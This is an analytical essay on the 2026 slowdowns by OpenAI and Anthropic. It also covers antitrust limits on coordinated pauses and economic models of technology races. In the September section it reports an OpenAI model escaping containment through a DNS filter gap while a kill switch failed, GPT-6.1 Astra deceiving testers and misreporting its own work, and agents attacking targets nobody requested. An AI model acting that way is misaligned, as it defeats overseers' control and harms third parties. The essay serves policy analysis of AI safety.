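By then, employees of several companies were talking about slowing down. Over the summer, some of them signed an open letter asking for a way to slow frontier development if necessary. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories included Dario Amodei and Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

On 6 September Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Two days later Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher who resigned in protest, accused both companies of racing towards AI that could improve itself. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) found that executives increasingly thought they could not safely slow down alone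 and wanted governments or rivals to impose restraint on everyone.

By 11 September Sam Altman had told OpenAI's staff that the company was open to slowing down alongside other leading laboratories, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). Amodei's essay came out on 12 September, so Altman's remark can't have been a response to the published version, though he may have known it was coming.

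Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. And in the Hugging Face hack, a group of AI agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

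He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of the time. He argued that current models are useful to study, so even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that companies first admit outside evaluators, then agree on common standards and limits on speed within democratic countries, and finally seek agreement with other governments. Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators, which does not require it to slow its training.

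Altman publicly endorsed "pacing" on 13 September. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) noted that he echoed Amodei's language and accepted that putting safety first would require sacrifices. In Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he supports shared standards and independent auditors but says that pacing does not mean stopping. In *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), he told Fortune that OpenAI should not train or release a model without a convincing case that people could control it.

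The timing and wording suggest that Altman was answering Amodei in public. But he had already told staff much the same thing, and OpenAI had paused training a month earlier. Amodei probably had more influence on what Altman said that weekend than on what OpenAI did.

### The September stop and the loss of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September an OpenAI research model escaped from a restricted training environment. It found a gap in the filter on DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. A kill switch also failed. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models that day and resumed on 1 October.

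Accounts differ on how much training OpenAI stopped. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, writes that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, writes that the company suspended the training in which those models use tools. Under this narrower account, other training, including pretraining, could have continued.

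OpenAI kept launching models during those eleven days, including GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol. A company that stops training can still launch models it has already trained, so a short stop may not affect its launch dates.

On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had called off the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the model it had intended to run ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex. Stanciuc reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in tests and sometimes gave a false account of what it had done. Jain said that the model had become less lazy but had not met OpenAI's standard for staying within its authorisation and reporting on its work. OpenAI decided to make its next models safer instead of releasing this one.

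Unlike the pauses in training, this loss was noticeable to buyers. It lasted about seven weeks, if OpenAI's next main model, released on 17 November, counts as the replacement.

OpenAI's competitors released new models without waiting for it. Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the day the news about GPT-6.1 came out, priced a third below the previous version according to Auton AI News' *This Week in AI* (2026). Google followed with Gemini 4 Argon two days later, and DeepSeek also kept releasing models. Anthropic and Google must have finished their models before they heard about GPT-6.1, so these launches were not attempts to exploit OpenAI's trouble.

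The pauses did not reduce the industry's building plans either, since late deliveries caused the only cut among the four largest spenders in October.

### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Ortutay reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. The company kept selling its existing models. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running trained models) to alignment work.

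Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait after training each model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the new model for research into making later models more capable. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps to build a better one. Amodei had previously called for 60 days (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

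Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a typical lead is three months, six weeks is nearly half of it. The delay looks smaller compared with Anthropic's own speed. METR, which Anthropic had allowed to inspect internal data and interview staff, estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if Anthropic did nothing for six weeks, 46 weeks at that speed would bring almost 1.8 times the previous year's progress. Only pretraining has stopped, so the actual loss is probably less than six weeks of progress.

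Nine months after giving up its promise to pause, Anthropic delayed a model without waiting for its competitors. The two decisions are compatible, because a company can accept a delay that it chooses and can end, while a binding promise might have kept it waiting for years.

A few hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared safety standards, and Altman pointed to the September stop as evidence that OpenAI would wait when necessary. According to Lotz, both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at some disadvantage against competitors. The reports on the two posts mention no new delay at OpenAI.

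OpenAI may have rushed out its post because of Amodei's. But the company had been making similar arguments since August, and 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT, would have been a natural date for a statement about the future.

### Accidents, rivals or a shortage of chips

Here are the main decisions and the best evidence on what caused them:

| Decision | Best-supported cause | Evidence that a rival's slowdown mattered |
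| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's August pause | The Hugging Face hack and the results on Astra | None, since OpenAI went first |
| OpenAI's September stop | A model's escape on 20 September | Very little |
| Withdrawal of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in OpenAI's own tests | Weak, though calls to slow down may have added pressure |
| Anthropic's November delay | A higher internal standard for alignment and security | Possible, because OpenAI had also lost time |

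OpenAI stopped training on the day its model escaped. The escape explains the timing much better than Amodei's essay, published eight days earlier, and OpenAI would almost certainly have stopped even if Anthropic had said nothing.

OpenAI had more choice about whether to delay GPT-6.1 Astra. The tests had found dishonest behaviour rather than a break-in, and a more impatient company might have released the model with a warning. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) places the decision within a wider push to slow down. Altman had just told the public that safety should decide the pace, so releasing the model would have been awkward for him. That pressure came from public discussion of AI, since no rival had withdrawn a comparable model that month.

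Anthropic, by contrast, was clearly influenced by a competitor's accident, though not by its restraint. Amodei gave the Hugging Face hack as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down, and wrote that every frontier company should act as if it had suffered the accident itself. This fits the broad definition of action-reaction, because an accident at OpenAI led Anthropic to argue for doing less. Airlines learn from one another's crashes in a similar way, and that isn't usually called a race.

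OpenAI's pauses may also have meant that Anthropic lost less ground by delaying. RogerDearnaley suggested this in a comment on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). OpenAI's two stops add up to about three and a half weeks. If both companies had lost comparable work, Anthropic's six-week delay would have set it back only about two and a half weeks relative to OpenAI. The work was not really comparable, though, and Amodei didn't mention OpenAI's pauses as a reason for the delay. Without a private message or an earlier schedule to confirm that they influenced the decision, they are only a plausible motive.

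A shortage of computing capacity might explain some of the restraint, and may have made the pauses less painful for OpenAI, because pausing training would have freed chips for the subscribers it was struggling to serve in September. But a company that only needed chips would have had no reason to single out work that could reach the internet, or to begin on the day of an escape.

Weak safeguards explain the slowdowns better than scarce chips do. OpenAI admitted that its monitoring had not covered all the training and other work in which models used tools. Anthropic said that it wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had. These admissions are somewhat embarrassing for companies that sell their models as safe, so they are more believable than a general statement about responsibility.

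### Whether the pauses were real

Many people suspected that the pauses were for show. In *OpenAI заявила о паузе в гонке ИИ, но эксперты ей не поверили*, the experts interviewed by the Russian business station BFM.ru doubted that OpenAI would really give its competitors time, and thought publicity might be part of the motive. According to Curi and colleagues, New York State Assembly member Alex Bores complained more generally that technology companies say one thing in public and pay lobbyists to do the opposite.

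Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, raised the more specific doubt that Anthropic might just have finished pretraining some models and be about to spend the next weeks on the later stages of training anyway. It could then call this a pause without changing its plans. Another commenter noticed that the six weeks would end at about the time a new Congress met, which would be convenient for a company asking for a particular law.

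Other commenters thought a fake slowdown was unlikely. One expected an employee to expose it, and another argued that Anthropic would be throwing away its reputation for a very small gain. Anthropic also now has public shareholders, who can sue if the company makes a false statement that affects its share price. These risks deter outright lies, but they do less to deter the company from truthfully announcing a delay that would have happened anyway.

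The best evidence would be a schedule made before the decision. If it shows that Anthropic had booked chips and staff for a pretraining run in November, and the run did not start, the company changed its plan. Records of how the chips were used instead would show whether it had just moved the work to another project. Public launch dates can't answer the question for months, because a model that enters pretraining in January would reach customers long afterwards.

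Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators would let outsiders see such records. The evaluators would work inside a company with access like an employee's, check whether it keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. Government supervisors already work among bank staff in this way. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) says that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. METR's estimate of the company's speed suggests that outsiders can measure progress if they get enough data. A second estimate in the spring could show whether the delay had any effect.

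Evaluators would still depend on the company for access unless a law required it. They might also miss a large training run on computers rented under another name. And a company that admits evaluators can show its rivals that it has stopped, but it can't check on them the same way unless each of them admits evaluators too.

### Why the companies can't simply agree

An open agreement to slow down would address companies' fear of pausing alone, but it might be illegal. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

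American antitrust law treats some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal in themselves. For others, courts apply the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. An agreement to train fewer or weaker models is risky because it restricts what the companies offer their customers. Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) warned in June, nearly three months before the suit, that antitrust law might prevent the kind of coordinated pause Anthropic had raised.

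The law generally allows a company to watch its rivals and copy them, as long as it makes its own decision. The subscribers therefore have to show that the companies agreed, and similar opinions from several executives in the same week are not enough by themselves. A court would face much the same difficulty as anyone studying the AI race, since companies may act alike because they agreed, because one is reacting to another, or because the same accident frightened them all.

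The risk of a lawsuit also affects what executives say about their motives. If OpenAI wrote that it had paused because Anthropic was ready to pause too, a plaintiff could use the sentence as evidence. Attributing every delay to the company's own safety standards is much safer. So when neither company cites the other's restraint as a reason for its own, that is weaker evidence that they acted independently than it would be if neither feared being sued.

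Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to let companies discuss safety. Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. They may disagree less than it seems, because companies can share test methods or report accidents to one another without limiting what they sell, and much of that is probably already legal. In his essay, Amodei also proposes common limits on the speed of progress and writes that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

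Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argued that fear of an antitrust investigation may discourage even harmless cooperation, such as joint testing and information sharing, when it would plainly be useful. Lawyers who are unsure what the rules allow will usually advise their clients not to take part.

One remedy that would not need a new law is for the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce antitrust law, to publish guidance saying that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason, as an article in Lawfare proposes. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance. But guidance only describes what the agencies intend to do, so customers could still sue, as the subscribers did.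 Guidance on research also would not necessarily cover an agreement to delay a model.

### What the White House Accord adds

On 29 September, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general. Amodei says the Accord encourages industry-wide steps similar to the embedded evaluators he had proposed.

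In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the owner of SpaceXAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Most of these companies already have safety teams, so the auditors are the more important addition. The companies will have to hire them a month before the standards are due, so at first the auditors may have little to check against except the companies' own promises.

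The Accord reduces the disadvantage of going first. If only one company hires an auditor, it bears the cost and exposes its mistakes while its rivals' mistakes stay hidden. If six companies do so by the same date, none of them loses much by comparison. The government's involvement also makes the Accord look less like a private deal among competitors, although official encouragement doesn't by itself exempt companies from antitrust law. Auton AI News reports that the Accord has raised concerns about monopoly, which are reasonable if large companies help to write standards that smaller ones can't afford to meet.

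Neither deadline limits how fast a company may train its models. An auditor could confirm that Anthropic had delayed its pretraining, but the December timetable would not require Google or Meta to do the same. In his November essay, Amodei asks for a law that would impose such delays by blocking companies from training or releasing models beyond certain levels of capability until safety and security had improved to match. Companies could obey it without agreeing with one another, so they could all slow down at once without risking a suit like the subscribers'.

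## What studies of technology races predict, and how the cases compare

When OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September 2026, Google and Anthropic kept launching theirs. Richardson's equations predict that they would have slowed down a little. In economists' models of research races, companies can respond to a rival by speeding up or slowing down, depending on who is ahead and what the winner gets. Economists have tested some of these ideas on drug companies and disk-drive makers, whose records are better than those outsiders have on AI companies.

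### A contest for one prize

Suppose several companies compete for a prize worth V, and each company's chance of winning is its share of total spending. A company that spends 30 while its only rival spends 10 wins three times out of four. Nobody gets any money back, whoever wins. (Economists call this a Tullock contest, after the American economist Gordon Tullock.)

If a company spends x and its rival spends y, the company's expected profit is

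Vx/(x + y) − x

The company should keep adding money as long as one more dollar raises its expected winnings by more than a dollar. The gain from one more dollar is Vy/(x + y)². Setting this equal to 1 gives the company's best response:

x = √(Vy) − y

For a prize of 100, the best responses are these:

| Rival spends | Company's best response | Company's chance of winning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 16 | 80% |
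| 16 | 24 | 60% |
| 25 | 25 | 50% |
| 49 | 21 | 30% |
| 81 | 9 | 10% |

A company spends more as a weaker rival raises its spending, until both spend 25. If the rival spends more than that, the company cuts back, because better odds now cost more than they are worth. So when the weaker company raises its spending, the stronger one spends more too, but when the stronger company raises its spending, the weaker one spends less.

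With n equal companies competing for a prize worth V, each spends V(n − 1)/n². If the prize is worth 100, two companies spend 25 each and four spend 18.75 each, so total spending rises from 50 to 75 although each company spends less. Expected profit per company falls from 25 to 6.25. With ten companies, total spending would be 90. Adding rivals can't make spending grow without limit, as it can in Richardson's equations, because the companies never spend more in total than the prize is worth.

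Companies may also value the prize differently, a case that *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) solves in general. Uneven contests draw less total spending than even ones, and some companies do best by staying out. If the prize is worth 100 to one company and 50 to its rival, they spend about 22 and 11, a third less in total than two companies that both value it at 100. A third company facing two that value the prize at 100 would spend nothing unless it valued the prize at more than 50.

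The model's biggest omission is the investment a company would make even without rivals. In the contest, a sole company can win the prize by spending almost nothing, so the model attributes all spending to rivalry by assumption. Suppose instead that a company that spends x also earns 10√x from customers, whatever its rival does. A sole company then spends 25. Two companies that also compete for the prize spend about 65 each, which is more than 50, the sum of the 25 that customers alone would justify and the 25 that the contest alone would. Customers repay part of every extra dollar, which makes it cheaper to compete. As in Richardson's equations, the spending doesn't divide neatly into a part due to rivalry and a part due to demand.

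The contest also happens only once, has only one winner and offers a prize of fixed size. AI companies compete again with each new model, and several earn money at the same time.

### Being ahead, being behind and taking care

In a race that lasts for years, competitors can see who is ahead and adjust their effort. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) models two competitors whose progress depends partly on effort and partly on luck. In the model, the leader tries harder than the follower, and both try harder as the gap between them narrows. A follower that has fallen far behind has little chance of winning, so it spends less, and the leader can then ease off too.

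*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* concludes that a follower should drop out if the leader can make sure of staying ahead to the end. Even a follower with nearly as good a chance as the leader will not compete unless it can jump ahead. AI companies have overtaken one another often enough that a company that is behind today has some reason to keep spending. Google, for example, went from the weak first version of Bard to Gemini 3 in under three years.

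*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) deals with safety, which neither of the earlier papers does. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill and chooses a level of precaution from 0 to 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its level of precaution, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's level of precaution is also the probability that its AI is safe, so if the winner chose 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30%.

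Each team also has a level of "enmity" towards the others. At 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. With enmity at 1 and skill anywhere between 0 and 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Four teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's skill, not even its own | 0% | 50% |
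| Only its own skill | 33% | 60% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 61% |

More teams make disaster more likely in this model, and so does more information. When all the teams know one another's skill, the leader's precautions equal its lead divided by the enmity, so a leader that is further ahead is more careful. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead takes precautions of only 0.3, because if it took more, the runner-up would find it worthwhile to take a risk and overtake it. Halving the enmity also lowers the risk, from the 42% in the table to 23%.

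Anthropic's safety policy follows nearly the same rule. It commits the company to a delay when it has a clear lead, but not when it is in a close race with a careless competitor. In the model, however, each team chooses its precautions only once, while a real company can stop partway when a test goes badly, as OpenAI did twice in 2026.

### Models of AI companies from 2026

In 2026, economists published several models of races between AI companies. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) assume that companies divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more companies, the companies shift some of those resources from safety to speed. If the market is large enough, companies race even though they expect reaching their goal to leave them worse off, presumably because it would be worse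 to let a rival get there first.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), by an economist at Texas A&M University, uses a more detailed model to estimate how much rivalry speeds companies up. In the model, three companies move from AI that can automate the engineering of AI models to AI that beats human experts in every field. They take 18 months if they race, with a 75% chance of catastrophe, and 69 months if they follow a common rule that maximises their joint profits, with a 6% chance.

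These outcomes differ because each company wants to win the prize and counts only its own third of the danger that its speed creates, while the other two bear the rest. Removing the contest for the prize first would cut the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the total reduction under the common rule. If companies were first made to count all the danger they create, the risk would fall to 33%, and removing the contest would then account for only 39% of the total reduction. Gan reports the contest's share for both orders and the average of the two, 65%.

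These figures illustrate how the forces combine, but they can't measure how much rivalry matters in the real industry. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would put half their computing power into research. The companies in the model earn nothing from customers during the race, so rivalry has to explain almost everything that impatience and disregard for shared danger do not. If the contest is half as decisive, the race takes 29 months instead of 18, and the risk is 49%.

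In Gan's model, when one company slows down, its rivals may slow down too or may speed up, depending on how large the prize is compared with what each company keeps even if it loses. With three companies, rivals follow a small slowdown only if the prize is more than three times what a losing company keeps. With four companies, it must be more than eight times that amount. A crowded industry is therefore less likely to follow one company's example. In Gan's main case, the prize is exactly three times what a losing company keeps, so rivals ignore a small slowdown and only partly follow a big one.

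Safety audits do not slow the race in this model either. If every company had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the risk would fall from 75% to about 54%. But the companies would also raise their research share from 50% to 75%, the most the rule would allow, which would offset some of the benefit.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines how far two companies will push a dangerous technology before they stop for good. A company continues as long as another step would raise its future profits by a larger percentage than the chance of disaster it adds. For example, if another month of development carries a 2% chance of ending the business, the company continues if that month would raise profits by 3% but stops if it would raise them by only 1%. A company without a rival makes the same calculation, so it also advances to some point. Fudenberg and Koh assume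 that a rival makes each step at least as valuable, so competition can push the technology further. But in several of their examples, the extra distance is small if each company immediately sees when the other stops.

That result changes if companies learn late what their rivals have done. A company that cannot tell whether its rival has stopped would rather stop second, and if detection is slow enough, both may race until disaster strikes. When the danger is high, each company prefers to stop only if the other does. Demis Hassabis expressed roughly this preference in January 2026, when he answered "I think so" to an interviewer who asked whether he would support a pause if all his competitors joined it.

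Companies can also pause and start again, as OpenAI did. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time while safety knowledge advances steadily. At low levels of danger, both race. At intermediate levels, they may race or hold each other back, depending on what each expects of the other. At high levels, racing at full speed no longer makes sense for either company. The threat of a future race can keep both patient, but only if each can see what the other is doing. If companies can hide new capabilities until launch, one can build a large lead before the other responds.

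This conflicts with Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information makes a race more dangerous. The results differ because teams in the 2013 model choose only once, so they can use the knowledge that a rival is close only to decide how many precautions to drop. In the 2026 model, teams can respond to a rival's acceleration by accelerating too, and that prospect discourages the rival from speeding up. AI companies can respond to each other within weeks, so the newer model describes them better, and it supports Amodei's proposal for outside evaluators inside each company. However, *Racing to Ruin* finds that faster detection sometimes backfires, because a company then loses less by waiting for its rival to stop first.

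Competition can speed up or delay a launch. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that companies launch too early when being first brings a large advantage, but may also wait so that a competitor bears the expense of discovering the risks.

All of these models assume that companies calculate well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a racing game in pairs. Each round, players chose between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more right away but raised the chance of a setback if they won or tied. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

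The researchers expected players to be safer when the maximum chance of a setback was 90% instead of 60%, but they found no difference. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that an unsafe choice by a rival multiplied the odds of an unsafe choice in the next round by about 1.8. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this result was weaker and depended on how the researchers analysed the data. Another experiment should confirm both patterns before anyone relies on them, because the researchers found them only after their original predictions had failed. The players were also individuals with small stakes and, unlike AI companies, had no board, customers or legal department.

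### Drug research: a race that the budgets did not show

Drug companies appear to race each other. In 1977, Squibb patented captopril, the first of a family of blood pressure pills called ACE inhibitors. Competitors followed with similar drugs, and there were at least a dozen by the late 1990s. Textbooks often explain research races with the example of two drug companies chasing one patent.

*Racing To Invest?* (Cockburn and Henderson, 1994) tested whether the companies behaved this way. Ten large companies, five American and five European, gave the researchers confidential figures on individual research programmes over more than 17 years. Together, these companies carried out about a quarter of the world's drug research. Cockburn later described the work in a chapter of *Risk & Return* (1999), a book from Britain's Office of Health Economics.

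The researchers first tested whether a company spent more on a type of drug, such as ACE inhibitors, when its competitors did. They had to control for discoveries that could draw every company into a field at once. One way they did this was to identify the 100 most cited life sciences papers each year and treat each as a possible trigger for investment. With these controls, the link between rivals' spending disappeared. The best predictor of a company's spending on a programme was its own spending on it the year before.

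They then measured results by counting important patents per dollar. They found that a company whose competitors were 10% more productive than average was itself about 2% more productive, probably because companies learned from one another's discoveries. In a race for a single prize, a rival's success should instead leave less for everyone else.

Cockburn and Henderson concluded that their results did not support simple tit-for-tat spending. But they cautioned that companies might still be acting strategically, since in theory strategic behavior can produce many spending patterns. They studied only drug discovery, not the costly trials that follow. Cockburn also noted that a company far behind may give up, which would weaken the link between rivals' budgets too.

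The contest model also shows that rivalry can drive spending even when companies barely react to changes in each other's budgets. When two equal companies each spend 25, a small change by one has almost no effect on the other's best response. Even if one company raises its spending from 16 to 25, the other's best response rises only from 24 to 25. A study of such companies would find almost no correlation between their budgets, although all of their spending would be due to rivalry. For the same reason, the lack of a clear new round of increases in AI companies' capital expenditure in October 2026 is little evidence of how much the four biggest spenders would spend without rivals.

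Half a dozen similar chatbots don't prove that AI companies are racing. Drug companies' budgets did not show a race, even though the companies produced a dozen similar pills. Repeating the drug study for AI would require data on each company's spending by project and a list of shared shocks, such as new chips and influential papers.

AI companies may not react to rivals as calmly as drug companies did, though. Drug research offers many separate prizes, so one company can succeed with a drug for depression while another succeeds with one for heart disease. The leading AI companies sell general models to many of the same customers. Drug companies' budgets also changed little from year to year, while the four largest AI spenders have raised theirs too steeply for habit to explain.

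### Disk drives: followers that tried harder

Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, studied makers of computer disk drives because their industry seemed especially suitable for detecting a race. He found that companies that trailed the leader innovated more, after allowing for technological opportunities, shortages of money, and companies entering or leaving the business.

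This is the opposite of what Harris and Vickers predicted. Lerner found that it fit the economist Jennifer Reinganum's theory, in which a leader has less to gain from a new product because it partly replaces one that already earns money. Igami (2013), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, later estimated the strength of this effect among disk-drive makers between 1981 and 1998. Established companies could innovate at lower cost than newcomers and had good reason to move first, but they moved later. Their fear of hurting sales of their existing drives explained at least 51% of the delay.

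The AI industry resembles the disk-drive industry more than the drug industry in several ways. Customers compare products on published performance measures, each generation replaces the last within a year or two, and many buyers can switch suppliers. If AI companies behave like the disk-drive makers, those behind should compete hardest. xAI did so with its Memphis data centre, and Google with its rapid Gemini 4 launches.

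Lerner also found that the effect was weaker when many new companies entered or when companies made drives for their own use. Meta makes models partly for its own apps, so by this logic it should have reacted less than its competitors. Instead it has reacted more, with its four war rooms, its offers to OpenAI's researchers and the fastest growth in capital expenditure of the four big spenders in 2025. Perhaps Meta doesn't regard its models as parts for its own products, or this finding about disk drives doesn't apply to AI models.

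### The seven cases side by side

The cases differ in what set them off and in what the companies changed:

| Case | Trigger | Delay | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT and Google, 2022–23 | ChatGPT's release | Weeks for staff, 68 days for Bard | Staff and launch date, then the merger of two laboratories |
| DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | R1 and its popularity | 6 days at Meta, 11 at OpenAI | Staff at Meta; how much reasoning OpenAI showed, and perhaps some launch dates |
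| OpenAI's code red, 2025 | Gemini 3 | 13 days | Staff, chips and a delayed advertising business; probably a launch date |
| Launches on the same day | A rival's expected or actual launch | Minutes, or none if the company expected it | At most the date |
| Money, capacity and staff | Rivals' spending and job offers | Weeks for pay, none visible for budgets | Pay for certain, budgets perhaps |
| Safety rules | What rivals might do | None, since companies acted in advance | Safeguards, the promise to pause and time for testing |
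| Slowdowns, 2026 | Accidents and test results | Same day at OpenAI in September, about four months at Anthropic | Training, one cancelled model and staff |

They also differ in how well they do on the four tests:

| Case | Order and speed | Changed plan | Record of motive | Without the rival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT and Google | Fits | Strong | Strong: memo and recording | Bard some months later |
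| DeepSeek-R1 | Fits for small changes, not for budgets | Moderate | Moderate: Altman's public posts | Much the same spending |
| OpenAI's code red | Fits for staff, not for training GPT-5.2 | Strong | Strong: memo to staff | Milder cuts, GPT-5.2 a week or two later |
| Launches on the same day | Possible | Weak | Weak, except for GPT-4o | Different days, same models |
| Money, capacity and staff | Fits for pay, unclear for budgets | Strong for pay, weak for budgets | Strong for pay, mixed for budgets | Lower pay, unknown budgets |
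| Safety rules | Fits if companies acted in advance | Strong: old and new texts | Strong: published reasons | Anthropic's promise to pause probably still in place |
| Slowdowns | Fits only at Anthropic | Strong for GPT-6.1 Astra, uncertain at Anthropic | Mostly the companies' own safety problems | Much the same at OpenAI, perhaps a shorter delay at Anthropic |

Three reactions do well on all four tests: Google's reassignment of staff in December 2022, OpenAI's reassignment of staff in December 2025 and the bonuses OpenAI paid after Meta's job offers. All three involved staff, whom a company can reassign or pay more within weeks. No case offers comparable evidence that a company started a large pretraining run or built a data centre because of a specific move by a rival. Such decisions take months and have several causes, so even a large reaction would be harder to detect.

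The evidence of a reaction is usually good when a memo has leaked and usually weak when none has. OpenAI's internal messages have leaked often, which may make it look more reactive than companies with fewer leaks. OpenAI also either reacted or provoked the reaction in all seven cases, so they are weaker evidence about the whole industry than seven cases with no company in common would be.

The cases are well known partly because they looked like reactions at the time. The press rarely reports that a competitor launched a model and Google changed nothing. Cockburn and Henderson avoided this problem by studying every programme at their ten companies, including the unremarkable ones. Without a similar record for AI, the seven cases can show that companies sometimes react strongly, but not how often they ignore each other.

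### Which model fits which case

Google's behaviour before and after ChatGPT fits the disk-drive studies. It held back a chatbot that might have hurt its search business, much as the established companies in Igami's study delayed their new drives. Once it was behind, it hurried, as the trailing companies in Lerner's study did. Choi and colleagues add another reason for the wait. Google could learn from OpenAI's launch, without risking its own, that the public would put up with a chatbot's mistakes.

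The response to R1 looks more like drug research, where one company's discoveries helped others. DeepSeek's published method helped its competitors, and Tencent and Microsoft offered R1 to their own customers. Gan finds that if every company published its research at once, all of them would slow down to the pace of the common rule, because none could get ahead. American companies did not slow down after R1, but Gan's condition was not met, since most companies other than DeepSeek kept their best methods private. The price war in China can be explained without a theory of research races, because sellers of similar products routinely undercut each other.

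Harris and Vickers's model fits OpenAI's code red best. OpenAI was still ahead in users when Gemini 3 came out, but the gap was closing, and OpenAI responded with greater effort. The fit is imperfect because OpenAI mostly moved effort to ChatGPT from other projects, which the model does not include.

Same-day launches come closest to the simple contest, because the amount of attention available on a given day is nearly fixed and a company without rivals would have no reason to compete for it. The supply of experienced researchers is also nearly fixed in the short run, which is why Meta's offers raised pay at OpenAI so quickly.

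However, the simple contest can't explain the growth of capital expenditure. The four largest spenders planned to spend nearly five times as much in 2026 as they did in 2023. In the contest, adding competitors to two equal companies can at most double total spending, from half the prize's value towards all of it. For the same four companies to spend five times as much, they must therefore value the prize about five times as highly. The likely reasons are better models and more customers, which would have raised spending even without rivals. Rivalry may still explain why the companies spend such a large share of what they hope to win.

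Armstrong and colleagues' model fits the safety rules, especially the way Anthropic's commitments depend on its lead. It fits the slowdowns poorly, because it predicts that a company in a close race will take fewer precautions, and Anthropic delayed its next model when its lead was a few months at most. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a rise in danger can turn a race into mutual restraint without any agreement. This can explain the slowdowns if companies had come to think the danger was much greater after the Hugging Face hack.

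But mutual restraint requires both sides to hold back, and Google and Meta announced no pause of their own. That is closer to Gan's main case, in which rivals ignore one company's small slowdown.

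## Would the race go on without rivalry between states?

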